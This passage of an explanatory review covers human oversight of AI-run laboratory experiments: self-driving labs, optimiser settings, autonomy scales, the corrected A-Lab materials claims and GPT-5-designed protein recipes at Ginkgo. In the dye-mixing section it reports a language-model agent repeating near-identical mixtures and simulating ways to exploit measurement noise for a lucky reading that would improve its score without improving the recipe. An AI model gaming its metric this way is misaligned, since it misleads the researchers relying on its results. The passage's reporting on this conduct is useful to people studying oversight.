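# Human oversight and control of AI-automated experimentation in engineering and science

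## How an automated experiment works and which decisions it contains

AI-automated experimentation is the use of software to choose experiments, run them on machines and interpret the results. Researchers use it in chemistry, materials science and biology, and more recently in fluid mechanics and at large shared facilities such as particle accelerators. In a self-driving laboratory, software uses earlier results to choose each new experiment, and machines carry it out. Every experiment involves choices, from what to aim for to what to publish. Human oversight depends on who has decision authority, the right to make the choice, at each step.

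The idea of a self-driving laboratory is older than the term. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes a 1982 apparatus that separated mixtures of organic compounds, analysed the result and adjusted its solvents for the next attempt. A 1988 robot raised the yield of a reaction by altering the reaction time or the amount of one ingredient. The robot scientists Adam and Eve later applied the approach to biology, and since 2023 researchers have connected large language models to laboratory equipment.

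High-throughput laboratories and cloud laboratories are easy to confuse with self-driving laboratories. A high-throughput laboratory runs many experiments by machine. A cloud laboratory, as *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (2026) defines it, lets users submit experiments as code over the internet and receive the data remotely. In both, a person may still have chosen every experiment. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, argue that self-driving laboratories differ mainly in how they select experiments and adapt methods along the way.

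### Once round the loop

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a reaction gives the most product. She has tried 60, 75 and 90 °C and obtained yields of 58, 69 and 67 per cent. Working by hand, she would look at these results, pick a fourth temperature and heat another flask.

In a self-driving laboratory, a program takes over that routine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) breaks it into steps: represent what is known, select the next experiment, translate it into instructions for the equipment, carry it out, collect and analyse the data, update the model, and start again. This cycle is called the closed loop. A campaign is a series of experiments run towards one stated goal within set limits.

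The chemist's campaign contains at least eight decisions, and the first is the goal. If the goal is the highest yield, the temperature that gives the most product may also give the most impurity, and an optimiser won't account for impurity unless someone has set it up to measure it. Some aims are hard to express as a number. Canty and colleagues give the example of optimising for sustainability, which someone must first translate into toxicity scores, waste, cost or carbon footprint, and people disagree about how to measure each of these.

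The chemist then sets the search space, the range of conditions from which the software may choose. If the chemist enters 20 to 120 °C and the best temperature is 130 °C, the software will never test it. Safety limits are separate from the search space and rule out conditions that nobody may use, however promising they look. An interlock enforces such a limit by blocking an unsafe action, whatever the software or the operator requests. Software can also enforce limits. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that stores container volumes, maximum stirring speeds and incompatible chemicals as machine-checkable rules, and simulates each protocol against them before any hardware moves.

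The program then picks the next experiment and the machines execute it. Execution can still require decisions when something goes wrong. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) built a remote control that lets a person steer a laboratory's robot arm to recover from such failures. They tested it on an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. Canty and colleagues point out that the term "closed loop" often excludes restocking and maintenance.

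Someone must also decide how to interpret the data. A detector records a signal, and a rule converts that signal into a yield. An error in the rule directly affects the choice of the next temperature. The remaining decisions are when to stop the experiment and then what to claim publicly. A claim such as "The best temperature is 80 °C" may hold only for the vessel, batch and range tested. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, argue that existing systems can solve consequential problems in bounded fields but do not decide which question matters or what evidence supports a broader claim.

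A real campaign almost as simple as the chemist's shows how the eight decisions are made. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix food colouring and water until the mixture absorbed light the same way as a target sample.

| Decision | In the dye-mixing campaigns | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Match a target's light absorption at three wavelengths | Researchers |
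| Search space | Volumes of red, yellow and blue dye and of water | Researchers |
| Safety limits | Harmless liquids, always 250 microlitres in total | Researchers |
| Next experiment | The four volumes for the next well | Software |
| Execution | Pipetting, mixing, moving the plate | Robot |
| Reading of the data | Distance between measured and target absorption | Software, by a rule the researchers wrote |
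| Stopping | After 48 mixtures, about four hours | Researchers, beforehand |
| Public claim | Which method found a match, and how fast | Researchers |

Nobody touched the equipment during any of the six campaigns, but people had made most of the decisions in the table before the first drop was dispensed. One of those decisions was to use a light meter with filters for only three wavelengths. Mixtures that match at those three can differ at others, and for one target, two campaigns ended on mixtures with similar readings but visibly different colours. A person looking at the plates would have known that at least one of them was not the target colour. The software could not detect this because it judged matches only by the readings at those three wavelengths.

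### Automation, autonomy and the position of the human

Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms*, distinguish automation from autonomy, which people often treat as synonyms. Automation makes a process run without human intervention, while autonomy means that feedback and adaptive decision-making help determine how the system acts. In *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, Le Houx (2026) gives the example of a robot that changes samples a hundred times a second but has no autonomy because a fixed script sets the order.

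A laboratory can also have autonomy in its choice of experiments with hardly any automation, as when a program picks each temperature and a chemist heats the flask herself. This matters for oversight because how much of the work robots do doesn't show how many decisions people have handed over to a program. People have handed over more decisions in a busy room where they follow a program's choices than in an empty one where robots carry out a list that a person wrote.

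Automated experiments also differ in how closely people supervise them. With a human in the loop, a person must approve a step before it happens; for example, the program proposes 115 °C and waits. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Requiring approval gives firmer control in principle, but it takes more attention. The dye-mixing robot needed about four and a half minutes per mixture, so a person approving each one would have faced 48 requests in four hours, nearly all of them trivial. Watching takes less attention, but it depends on the person noticing problems in time.

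Laboratories can mix the two. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, a review of work with living cells and microbes, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026) recommend clear tiers that define when a system may only suggest an action and when it may act. They also recommend compulsory human checkpoints for measurements outside the expected range, and a log of what the system measured, proposed and did. Authors use the vocabulary inconsistently. Le Houx applies "human in-the-loop" to an arrangement in which the operator can veto significant deviations. If smaller steps go ahead without approval, that is closer to being on the loop. It is safer to ask what happens when the person does nothing, because if the experiment waits, the person is in the loop.

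### How an optimiser picks the next experiment

The most common method for choosing experiments in these laboratories is Bayesian optimisation. The first of its two parts is a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, based on the assumption that similar conditions give similar results. The model predicts the yield at each temperature the chemist has not tried and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The uncertainty is small near tested temperatures and large far from all of them.

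The second part is the acquisition function, the formula the optimiser uses to score possible experiments and pick the next one. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, stresses that the formula takes little computation. A program can score thousands of temperatures in the time it takes to warm one flask. The formula has to balance exploitation (refining what already looks good) with exploration (testing where little is known).

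One of the simplest acquisition functions is the upper confidence bound:

score = predicted value + k × uncertainty

For example, the two candidates might be condition A at 80 °C, which is close to temperatures the chemist has already tried, and condition B at 115 °C, which is far from all of them.

| Condition | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
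| A (80 °C) | 70 | 2 | 72 | 71 |
| B (115 °C) | 64 | 10 | 74 | 69 |

With the same data and model, the robot heats the next flask to 115 °C if k = 1 and to 80 °C if k = 0.5. The choice changes at k = 0.75, where both conditions score 71.5.

Suppose k is 1, the robot tries 115 °C and the yield is 61. The model now has a fourth point. Its uncertainty around 115 °C shrinks to little more than the measurement error, its predictions for neighbouring temperatures fall, and 80 °C is likely to rank first in the next round. Somebody chose k, perhaps weeks earlier and perhaps by leaving a default in place, and that value led to the test at 115 °C without anyone choosing the temperature itself.

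The parameter k, usually written as β in the literature, has no correct value that can be looked up. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes it as a tuning parameter for the user to choose. In *Machine Learning with Knowledge Constraints for Process Optimization* (2021), a study of solar-cell manufacturing, the researchers set it to 1 because that value had given a good balance in their earlier work. This choice is reasonable, but it is based on experience and habit rather than derivation.

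The choice of formula, like the number inside it, can change which candidate is selected. Two common alternatives compare each candidate with the best result so far, here 69. Probability of improvement measures only how likely a candidate is to beat 69. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, the chance is about 69 per cent for A and 31 per cent for B, so this formula favours A. Expected improvement measures the average gain over 69, counting a failure to beat it as zero. The average is about 1.4 points for A and 2.0 for B, so this formula favours B. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) notes that probability of improvement tends, as here, to stay near what already works.

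The scores also depend on the model's settings. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) lists several, including the assumed level of noise and the kernel, which expresses how fast results may change from one condition to the next. If the chemist sets the kernel to assume that yield changes only slowly with temperature, the uncertainty at 115 °C might drop from 10 to 5. With k still at 1 and A unchanged, A would then have the higher score, 72 to 69. A researcher who approves a campaign without looking at these settings approves the search space but lets whoever wrote the defaults determine the order of the experiments.

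### What changes with a language-model agent

An optimiser of this kind can only return a point inside the search space that someone defined for it. An agent, meaning a language model that plans steps and acts through software tools or instruments, has no such built-in boundary. Given the chemist's results, it might propose another solvent, suggest measuring the impurity too, or attribute the poor yield at 115 °C to a decomposing catalyst. These proposals concern the search space, the goal and the interpretation of the data, all of which people decide when they use the optimiser.

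*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which an operator asked for greener reaction conditions alongside a good yield, and the agent itself wrote the formula for "green". In another campaign, the agent advised changing the ingredients after the target had proved out of reach.

Qin and colleagues ran an agent and a Bayesian optimiser in the same dye-mixing loop, which makes the difference between them easier to see. The agent, the language model Claude Opus 5 with access to a programming tool, received only numbers and was not told that they stood for dyes. It matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. The optimiser needed 21 and 34 for the first two and never matched the third. With only one run per method and target, this is weak evidence for a general ranking. The optimiser also chose its first 12 mixtures at random, whereas the agent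 started with five well-spread ones, so a better opening design might have closed part of the gap.

Near the end, after concluding that the remaining error was measurement noise, the agent repeated near-identical mixtures to try to get a lucky reading. For the third target, it also ran simulations to find the best way to exploit the noise, without success. The campaign's score was the smallest measured error, so a lucky reading could improve the score without improving the recipe. The researchers could see why the agent repeated the mixtures because they had saved its written reasons for each choice.

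An agent may also fail to use the results it receives. Möller and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, who replaced the measured outcomes with randomly shuffled ones and found that the agents performed essentially as well as before. The candidates apparently came from what the model had learned in training. In such a loop, the measurements are returned to the agent but have little effect on what it proposes next.

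A fluent plan is therefore weak evidence of autonomy. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) calls instead for evidence that a system has the authority to act, uses feedback, recovers from errors, and works within constraints.

### Levels of laboratory autonomy

Several groups have tried to express an experiment's level of autonomy as one number. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) adapts the scale that car engineers use for automated driving.

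| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Essentially nothing | Essentially all the work |
| 1, investigator assistance | Single laborious tasks, such as pipetting | Set up each task |
| 2, partial autonomy | Checks its own operation, fills in details of a plan | Direct the work and link its stages |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Runs several full cycles | Step in for anomalies and at the end of a batch |
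| 4, highly autonomous investigation | Executes all protocols and routine analysis | Interpret data against the goals, adjust plans |
| 5, machine investigator | Runs the whole investigation | Set goals, receive results |

In 2020, Beal and Rogers put most laboratory work at Level 0. Five years later, Tobias and Wahab used a similar scale and placed most self-driving laboratories at Level 3, a few at Level 4 and none at Level 5. Work with living cells is less automated, and Helleckes and colleagues place most bioprocess automation at Levels 1 to 2. The dye-mixing robot fits Level 3.

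The placements are uncertain, since papers can put the same system at different levels. One well-known mobile robot moves around a chemistry laboratory operating the instruments, and once ran 688 experiments in eight days. Tobias and Wahab put it at Level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts it at Level 4. Tobias and Wahab put A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in California, at Level 4, as do Wu and colleagues, but Le Houx puts it at Level 5.

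The same level number can stand for different divisions of labour, with either people or the system deciding what the results mean. At Level 4 on Beal and Rogers's scale, people interpret the data against the goals and adjust the plans, whereas at Level 4 as Tobias and Wahab describe it, the system revises its own hypotheses as it works.

A single level also combines things that should be kept separate. Tobias and Wahab present an alternative scheme that scores software and hardware separately and then combines the scores. Under it, a laboratory where people choose every experiment and machines run the whole workflow is at Level 2, and so is one where a computer chooses every experiment, cycle after cycle, and people do all the work by hand. The combined level therefore does not show whether people or software decide the next experiment. It also does not measure quality or danger. King insists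 on reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk, since a Level 3 system may make an important discovery and a Level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work.

One remedy is to grade each kind of work separately. R&D World describes a framework, first published in the journal *SLAS Technology*, that does this for method, analysis and hypothesis, so a laboratory can be at the highest level for analysing data and the lowest for proposing ideas. This comes closer to covering the list of decisions, but the framework has no separate grades for safety limits, stopping or the public claim. It covers these with a general rule that people keep final authority, with a human check at every handover between designing, building, testing and learning.

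## A-Lab: a robotic laboratory whose conclusions people had to recheck

A team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder built A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California to make inorganic powders, such as oxides and phosphates, by mixing and baking solid ingredients. In November 2023 the team reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists soon objected that the software had misread many of the results. In the corrected paper the team counts 36 compounds and no longer presents them as new to science.

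### From a predicted compound to a baked powder

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), which the journal has since corrected, describes the system. The researchers first used a filtering program to draw up a list of target compounds. They started from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures with calculated energies, and cross-checked it against a similar database from Google DeepMind. They kept compounds that the Materials Project marked as theoretical and that were calculated to be stable or nearly stable, meaning that they would release little or no energy by breaking up into others.

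The researchers excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements. They also removed any composition listed in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from some 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should survive in open air, where A-Lab's robots work. The researchers chose 57 whose ingredients they could easily get.

Software wrote the first recipes. One model had learned from 33,343 published procedures which materials resemble each other, and proposed ingredients by analogy. Szymanski and colleagues give the example of a magnesium nickel phosphate in the paper's supplement. The first recipe used the most common published sources of magnesium, nickel and phosphorus. The next was adapted from the recipe for a barium magnesium phosphate, with nickel oxide replacing the barium ingredient. Another model proposed the baking temperature.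 Each target got up to five such recipes, all at one temperature so that the samples could be heated in the same furnace.

Robots then weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls, dried the slurry and baked up to eight samples at a time for four hours. They ground each product and put it in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan. People loaded the powders and containers beforehand, refilled them when they ran low, washed the sample holders and dealt with jams.

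### How the software read the results

A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to find out what had formed in the furnace. The atoms in a crystal repeat in regular layers, and X-rays scattered by successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, which depend on the distance between the layers. A detector records peaks at these angles, and their heights depend partly on which elements occupy which positions in the crystal. Each crystalline compound in the powder, called a phase, adds its own peaks, so a mixture produces overlapping patterns.

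The software identified phases with a separate neural network for each target, which the team trained on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that share its elements. It analysed each measured pattern with a hundred versions of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random, and used the share that agreed on a phase as a confidence score. The team simulated the targets' patterns from computed structures rather than giving the software measured ones. Such calculations overestimate crystal volume by about 4 per cent, which shifts the peaks, so the team first corrected the volumes with another model.

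A second program then checked the network's answer by Rietveld refinement. In this technique, the analyst assumes that certain phases are present, calculates the pattern they would give, and adjusts the amounts, crystal dimensions and other properties until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Human specialists usually decide which property to adjust next. At A-Lab, a program decided this after being trained on eight patterns, all from samples of a single lithium manganese oxide. The team tested it on three mixtures of two known ingredients and got reasonably accurate proportions. This is weak evidence that the program would work on the products of a campaign spanning 33 elements and 40 structural types.

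Even an excellent fit shows only that the assumed phases are compatible with the pattern. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Ceder's group, explains why other phases may fit equally well. Compounds with the same structure give nearly the same peaks, and the strong peaks of one phase can hide the weak peaks of another. Choosing between the candidates may require outside knowledge of the chemistry or another kind of measurement.

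### The 17-day campaign

When the software found that the target made up more than half of a sample by weight, A-Lab stopped working on that target. Otherwise, an active-learning program used earlier results to propose new recipes. It worked from a growing record of which pairs of ingredients react and what they form, and it avoided intermediate products that leave too little energy to drive the last step.

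Szymanski and colleagues describe one such search, for a calcium iron phosphate, in their supplement. Four literature-based recipes at 1,100 °C gave glassy samples with little of the target. The program tried the same ingredients at 800 °C, and all four recipes produced calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. According to the database, turning those two into the target would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom, a very weak driving force. The program therefore chose two untried combinations of ingredients. One followed the same route as before, but the other formed a different intermediate, with 77 millielectronvolts per atom still to release. At 1,000 °C this second combination gave the target at a yield of 75 per cent, and the search ended.

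Over 17 days, A-Lab tested 353 recipes. Some 30 per cent of them produced their target, and 36 of the 57 targets now count as made. Thirty of those 36 came from the literature-based recipes. Active learning improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had zero yield at first, so it accounts for about a sixth of the successes. The other 30 needed robots and good first guesses, but no feedback from the laboratory's own results.

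A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets. The team blamed 11 of these failures on slow reactions and three on errors in the computed energies. Longer heating, hotter furnaces and regrinding are standard remedies for slow reactions, but the active-learning program's search space did not include them. Researchers applied them by hand to the 11 slow targets and obtained two more compounds.

### The objections

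The dispute concerned the first published version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The team reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71 per cent, and wrote that to the best of its knowledge nobody had reported making 52 of the targets before. Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised "very serious problems" on X (Chemistry World, 2024). Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him and proposed a fuller analysis.

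In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined 43 compounds, the original 41 plus the two that people had obtained by hand, and concluded that none was new. They counted errors in the 36 compounds that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes, which is a different set from the 36 in the correction. A compound could have several errors.

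| Problem found by Leeman and colleagues | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one too badly to prove anything | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

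Only one of the 36, the calcium iron phosphate described above, has no error against it in their table.

The most common problem involves atomic disorder. In an ordered crystal of magnesium nickel oxide, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate positions, whereas in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because disordered ones are hard to calculate. The ordered version of a compound can therefore look like an undiscovered material even when chemists already know the disordered form.

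One of the two compounds that A-Lab's researchers had obtained by hand was such an oxide, with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The predicted ordered crystal should give an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has none. Leeman and colleagues also found that the crystal's dimensions matched those expected if ordinary magnesium oxide and nickel oxide had dissolved in each other in a three-to-one ratio. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

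In other cases, X-ray diffraction cannot establish whether the product is a new compound. Five of the products contained lead, antimony and a further metal, and chemists had described disordered versions of them in the 1980s. In the compound that also contains tin, the ordered and disordered forms give almost identical diffraction patterns because tin and antimony scatter X-rays very similarly. Leeman and colleagues showed that known compounds could explain the measured pattern, and argued that there was therefore no reason to infer a new one.

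For their refits, they had to reconstruct the measurements from images of the published graphs, and they did not call the results definitive. Their argument about the tin compound shows only that the evidence for a new material was missing, not that the ordered form was absent. This still undermines the original claim, because a team announcing a new material has to rule out the known ones.

Ceder replied to Palgrave's first comments on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he supplied further data to support the syntheses and wrote that a person could certainly do a better refinement. He added that "it was our objective to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", rather than what a human could do outside it. This is a reasonable defence of publishing imperfect automated fits, but it doesn't address the objection about novelty, because whether a compound is already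 known doesn't depend on who refined the pattern.

Susan Latturner, an outside chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach was very interesting and deserved prominent publication. But she thought a knowledgeable person would have to identify what such a laboratory had made until software could handle atoms sharing positions.

### What the correction changed

About two years after publication, *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues revised both the count and the claim. The team had reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the new analysis. The team confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive because known phases could also explain the patterns. They also removed a zinc chromium iron oxide because it had been in the training data by mistake.

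| | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that gave their target | 37% | 30% |
| Successes from literature-based recipes | 35 | 30 |
| What "new" means | No earlier synthesis known to the team, for 52 targets | New to the prediction platform |

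The team also changed "novel" to "inorganic" in the title and acknowledged that other chemists had already reported the same or a closely related composition for many targets. The team says that in each of the 36 remaining cases, the pattern fits satisfactorily only if the target is present. Many of the samples still contain prominent by-products.

The two sides still disagree about what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues accept a target in either ordered or partly disordered form, so they count the magnesium nickel oxide in the higher total of 38, which includes the two compounds made by hand. Leeman and colleagues regard the oxide as a familiar mixture.

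A later experiment shows how much the definition of success matters. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly so. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 met both criteria. Ten formed disordered variants of the predicted structure. The materials and method differ from A-Lab's, so the two success rates are not comparable.

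Di Gianluca and colleagues, who used no robots, also mistook known compounds for new ones. They found three of their compounds in the literature only after a later, more thorough search. They had relied mainly on the databases to screen out known compounds, and one compound that the Materials Project labelled theoretical was in a standard catalogue of measured crystals. A-Lab's team had relied on the same label. Automation makes this mistake more serious, since a laboratory that tests 21 recipes a day can produce doubtful discoveries faster than specialists can check them.

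### Which decisions failed, and who noticed

The campaign's bad decisions were about how to interpret the data and what to claim. In their review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate three things that an automated laboratory can get right or wrong: carrying out the intended experiment, using the result to choose the next one, and keeping a record that supports the claim. A-Lab's machines carried out experiments fairly reliably, with an average fault rate of about 3.9 per cent over a year and a half. Its active learning found six compounds that the first recipes had missed, but the evidence for its claims was weak.

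A-Lab stopped searching for a target once its software reported that the target made up most of the sample, so a false success would also end the search. The correction reduced the number of successful recipes from 130 to roughly 106. If the software had required stronger evidence to identify a target, A-Lab might have spent some of the 17 days trying other recipes for the doubtful targets.

Researchers also introduced errors. When the automated refinement gave a poor fit, they analysed the pattern by hand. Where they suspected disorder, they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered version and still counted the target as made. Leeman and colleagues list this substitution as an error in eight cases, mostly because the disordered version was already known. People had also chosen the test for novelty, and they wrote and signed the published claim, so they were answerable for it regardless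 of what the software had reported.

Neither the closed loop nor the journal's reviewers stopped the original claims from being published. Outside specialists were able to notice the problem because A-Lab's team had published its diffraction patterns and because the specialists knew how to refine a pattern by hand, a skill that may become rarer if software does most of the refining.

Ceder's group has since changed how its software reports uncertainty. The program Dara searches combinations of known phases, refines the promising ones and lists every combination that fits well. If a chemist hopes to have made a single new compound, Dara can show that explanation alongside a mixture of known compounds. A human expert then chooses between them or orders another measurement, such as an analysis of the elements in each grain. The 2023 system reported only a single answer. Comparing several takes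 expert time, which is scarce in a laboratory that runs day and night.

### What people decide at A-Lab in 2026

A-Lab now also uses language-model agents. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box, built for materials that air would spoil. Over 53 days in late 2025, it made and tested 352 samples of lithium chlorides in search of a solid that conducts lithium ions well enough for batteries.

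People designed the first 77 samples to test the equipment and give the agents some data. They submitted 12 more by hand. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed the other 263. One looked for odd results and designed experiments to explain them, while another looked for patterns and applied them to new compositions. After 289 samples, the researchers gave the pattern-finding agent a list of candidates from a Bayesian optimiser.

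The researchers themselves chose the type of crystal, the available metals and the definition of success for the search. They allowed only the agent that investigated odd results to change the baking temperature. People sealed each sample under a protective film before its X-ray measurement, and the electrical tests were only partly automated.

One of the agents' first 75 samples (1.33 per cent) met the standard for both purity and conductivity, compared with four of their last 75 (5.33 per cent), a fourfold improvement but only three more samples. None of the 77 human-designed samples met the standard, but this is weak evidence about human skill, since several were random compositions or were made to check the equipment.

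In their written reasons, the agents showed some of the caution that was missing in 2023. One group of samples conducted well but always contained 15 to 30 per cent of another phase. The agent flagged this as abnormal and suggested that the impurity might account for part of the conductivity. Follow-up experiments never removed the impurity without losing the performance. Fei and colleagues therefore suspect that the conductivity comes from the impurity, and they did not present the material as an unqualified success.

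Atomic order remains a problem. The agents often attributed differences in conductivity to how the metal atoms were arranged, which the laboratory had no instrument to check. Fei and colleagues suggest adding other measurements and having agents estimate their own uncertainty so that they can defer to a person when unsure. At present, a person reading the agents' explanations has to know which ones the equipment could have tested.

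*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a similar division of labour across A-Lab as a whole. People refine the machines, set the direction of research and decide what to test next, though an agent interprets results and proposes the next round. Judging by the sample counts from the lithium campaign, deciding "what to test next" seems to mean choosing the problem more than choosing each sample.

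### Repairing a halted run from a distance

People also have to get the laboratory running again when it stops. Sisson reports that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the robots stop and a graduate student gets an email and a message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the fault. This human-on-the-loop supervision works for faults that stop the machines, but a misread diffraction pattern doesn't stop them, so nobody gets a message about it.

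Some repairs require someone to move an object. Wu and colleagues built a remote-controlled robot arm for such repairs at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. To test it, they asked six people with little experience of remote control to resolve simulated faults in 86 trials. The operators saw the scene through a camera on the robot's wrist and steered with a six-way control knob. In some trials they used the knob for every movement, and in others they used separate keys for two of the rotations.

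With separate keys, the success rate for a vial transfer that had stopped halfway rose from 71 to 86 per cent, though this is a difference of only two trials out of 14 for each set-up. Operators also finished about 26 seconds sooner on average across the three faults. The harder tasks showed why the controls matter, since picking up a fallen vial requires the operator to tilt the arm and move it in every direction without hitting anything.

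Operators also improved with practice. In a second test, eight operators steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers. Fewer than half of their first two attempts succeeded, mostly because they overextended the arm or moved it into a position where they could no longer control it properly. By the sixth attempt, all eight succeeded. A laboratory that relies on remote repair therefore needs to train people before the first real fault. Regular refreshers would also make sense, since operators get few chances to practise in a reliable laboratory. Wu and colleagues tested short, staged tasks and only demonstrated the system in a working laboratory, so it is still unclear how much time remote repair would save over a long campaign.

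A laboratory must also decide who may restart the machines. In the system that Möller and colleagues describe, software restarts a halted campaign automatically unless the same fault would recur, as with an impossible recipe or a programming error. If the control program itself dies mid-campaign, the system puts the robot into an error state instead of showing the experiment as still running. A technician can give certification only at the computer beside the robot, so a remote agent cannot supply it. People in the room can see the same status information as the agent. This arrangement loses some of the convenience of A-Lab's remote repairs, but it puts someone on the spot who can see what the cameras might miss.

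## Two biology laboratories run by language models: Ginkgo and Chalmers

The hardest task at A-Lab was identifying what it had made. OpenAI, the developer of the language model GPT-5, and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud laboratory in Boston, largely avoided this problem by choosing to make a green fluorescent protein, which glows. Over six months, GPT-5 designed recipes for making the protein, and Ginkgo's robots mixed and measured them. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a robot scientist called Eve ran far fewer experiments, but its software also chose the biological questions.

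### How GPT-5 ran experiments at Ginkgo

A cell makes a protein by copying a gene into RNA and then reading the RNA to join amino acids in the right order. Cell-free protein synthesis does the same without living cells. Researchers break open bacteria, keep the fluid that contains the protein-making machinery (the lysate) and add DNA that encodes the protein they want. They also add amino acids, salts, an energy source, the building blocks of RNA and a buffer that keeps the acidity steady. Many of these ingredients affect one another, so finding a good mixture by adjusting them one at a time is slow.

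Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the two companies' loop in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The goal was the lowest cost per gram of protein, counting the lysate, the DNA and all other ingredients. GPT-5 wrote a file that specified the contents of a plastic plate with 384 small wells. Each plate could hold 78 recipes in four wells each, alongside controls and samples with known amounts of the protein. Robots dispensed the liquids, usually kept the plate at 30 °C for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed. Software converted brightness into grams per litre and returned the results to GPT-5, which analysed them in a notebook entry and designed the next plates.

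Before any design reached the robots, a validation program checked that the layout was correct, that the design included the required repeats and controls, that each reagent was in stock and that the robots could dispense the volumes. Because some designs failed, the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed. Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5, wrote the robots' instructions, and the program translated each approved design into them.

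The program checked whether the equipment could run a design, not whether the design was any good. Smith and colleagues found two fundamentally flawed plates among the 480 that the robots ran. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed volume of buffer to make room for other reagents, which overfilled the wells. In the other, a unit error in GPT-5's code meant that the wells contained only glucose and ribose, and no protein formed. Two in 480 is a low rate, but it describes GPT-5 and the validation program together, so we can't infer from it how often GPT-5 alone produced a bad design.

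Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* seems to describe the same overfilled plate. Joy Jiao of OpenAI recalls that GPT-5 tried to fit in as many new reagents as it could and ended up specifying a negative amount of water. Ginkgo's technicians noticed and ran the plate anyway, at a slightly larger volume. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, say they discovered the flaw only after the run. They added a rule to the validation program to prevent a repeat.

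In the first three rounds, the team also had a second language model review GPT-5's designs. The reviewer was told to act as the scientist in charge of a laboratory, and it criticised and scored each design. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling after the team dropped the reviewer. Smith and colleagues did not settle whether the scores helped. The experiment gives no evidence that a second model can replace an expert who reads the plans.

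### Six rounds and what people changed between them

People at the two companies chose the problem, what to optimise, and which parts of the design to leave to GPT-5. Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz that they brainstormed several problems before settling on cell-free synthesis (*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, 2026).

The published totals for the six rounds do not agree. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 different recipes. The plate counts for each round add up to 480, but the recipe counts add up to 28,008, and the paper's account of the rounds doesn't explain the missing 1,519. Later, the same paper gives totals of over 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes to the six rounds. The extra plates may have been trials and retests outside the main rounds.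 The per-round figures are the safest to use because each belongs to a described set of designs.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
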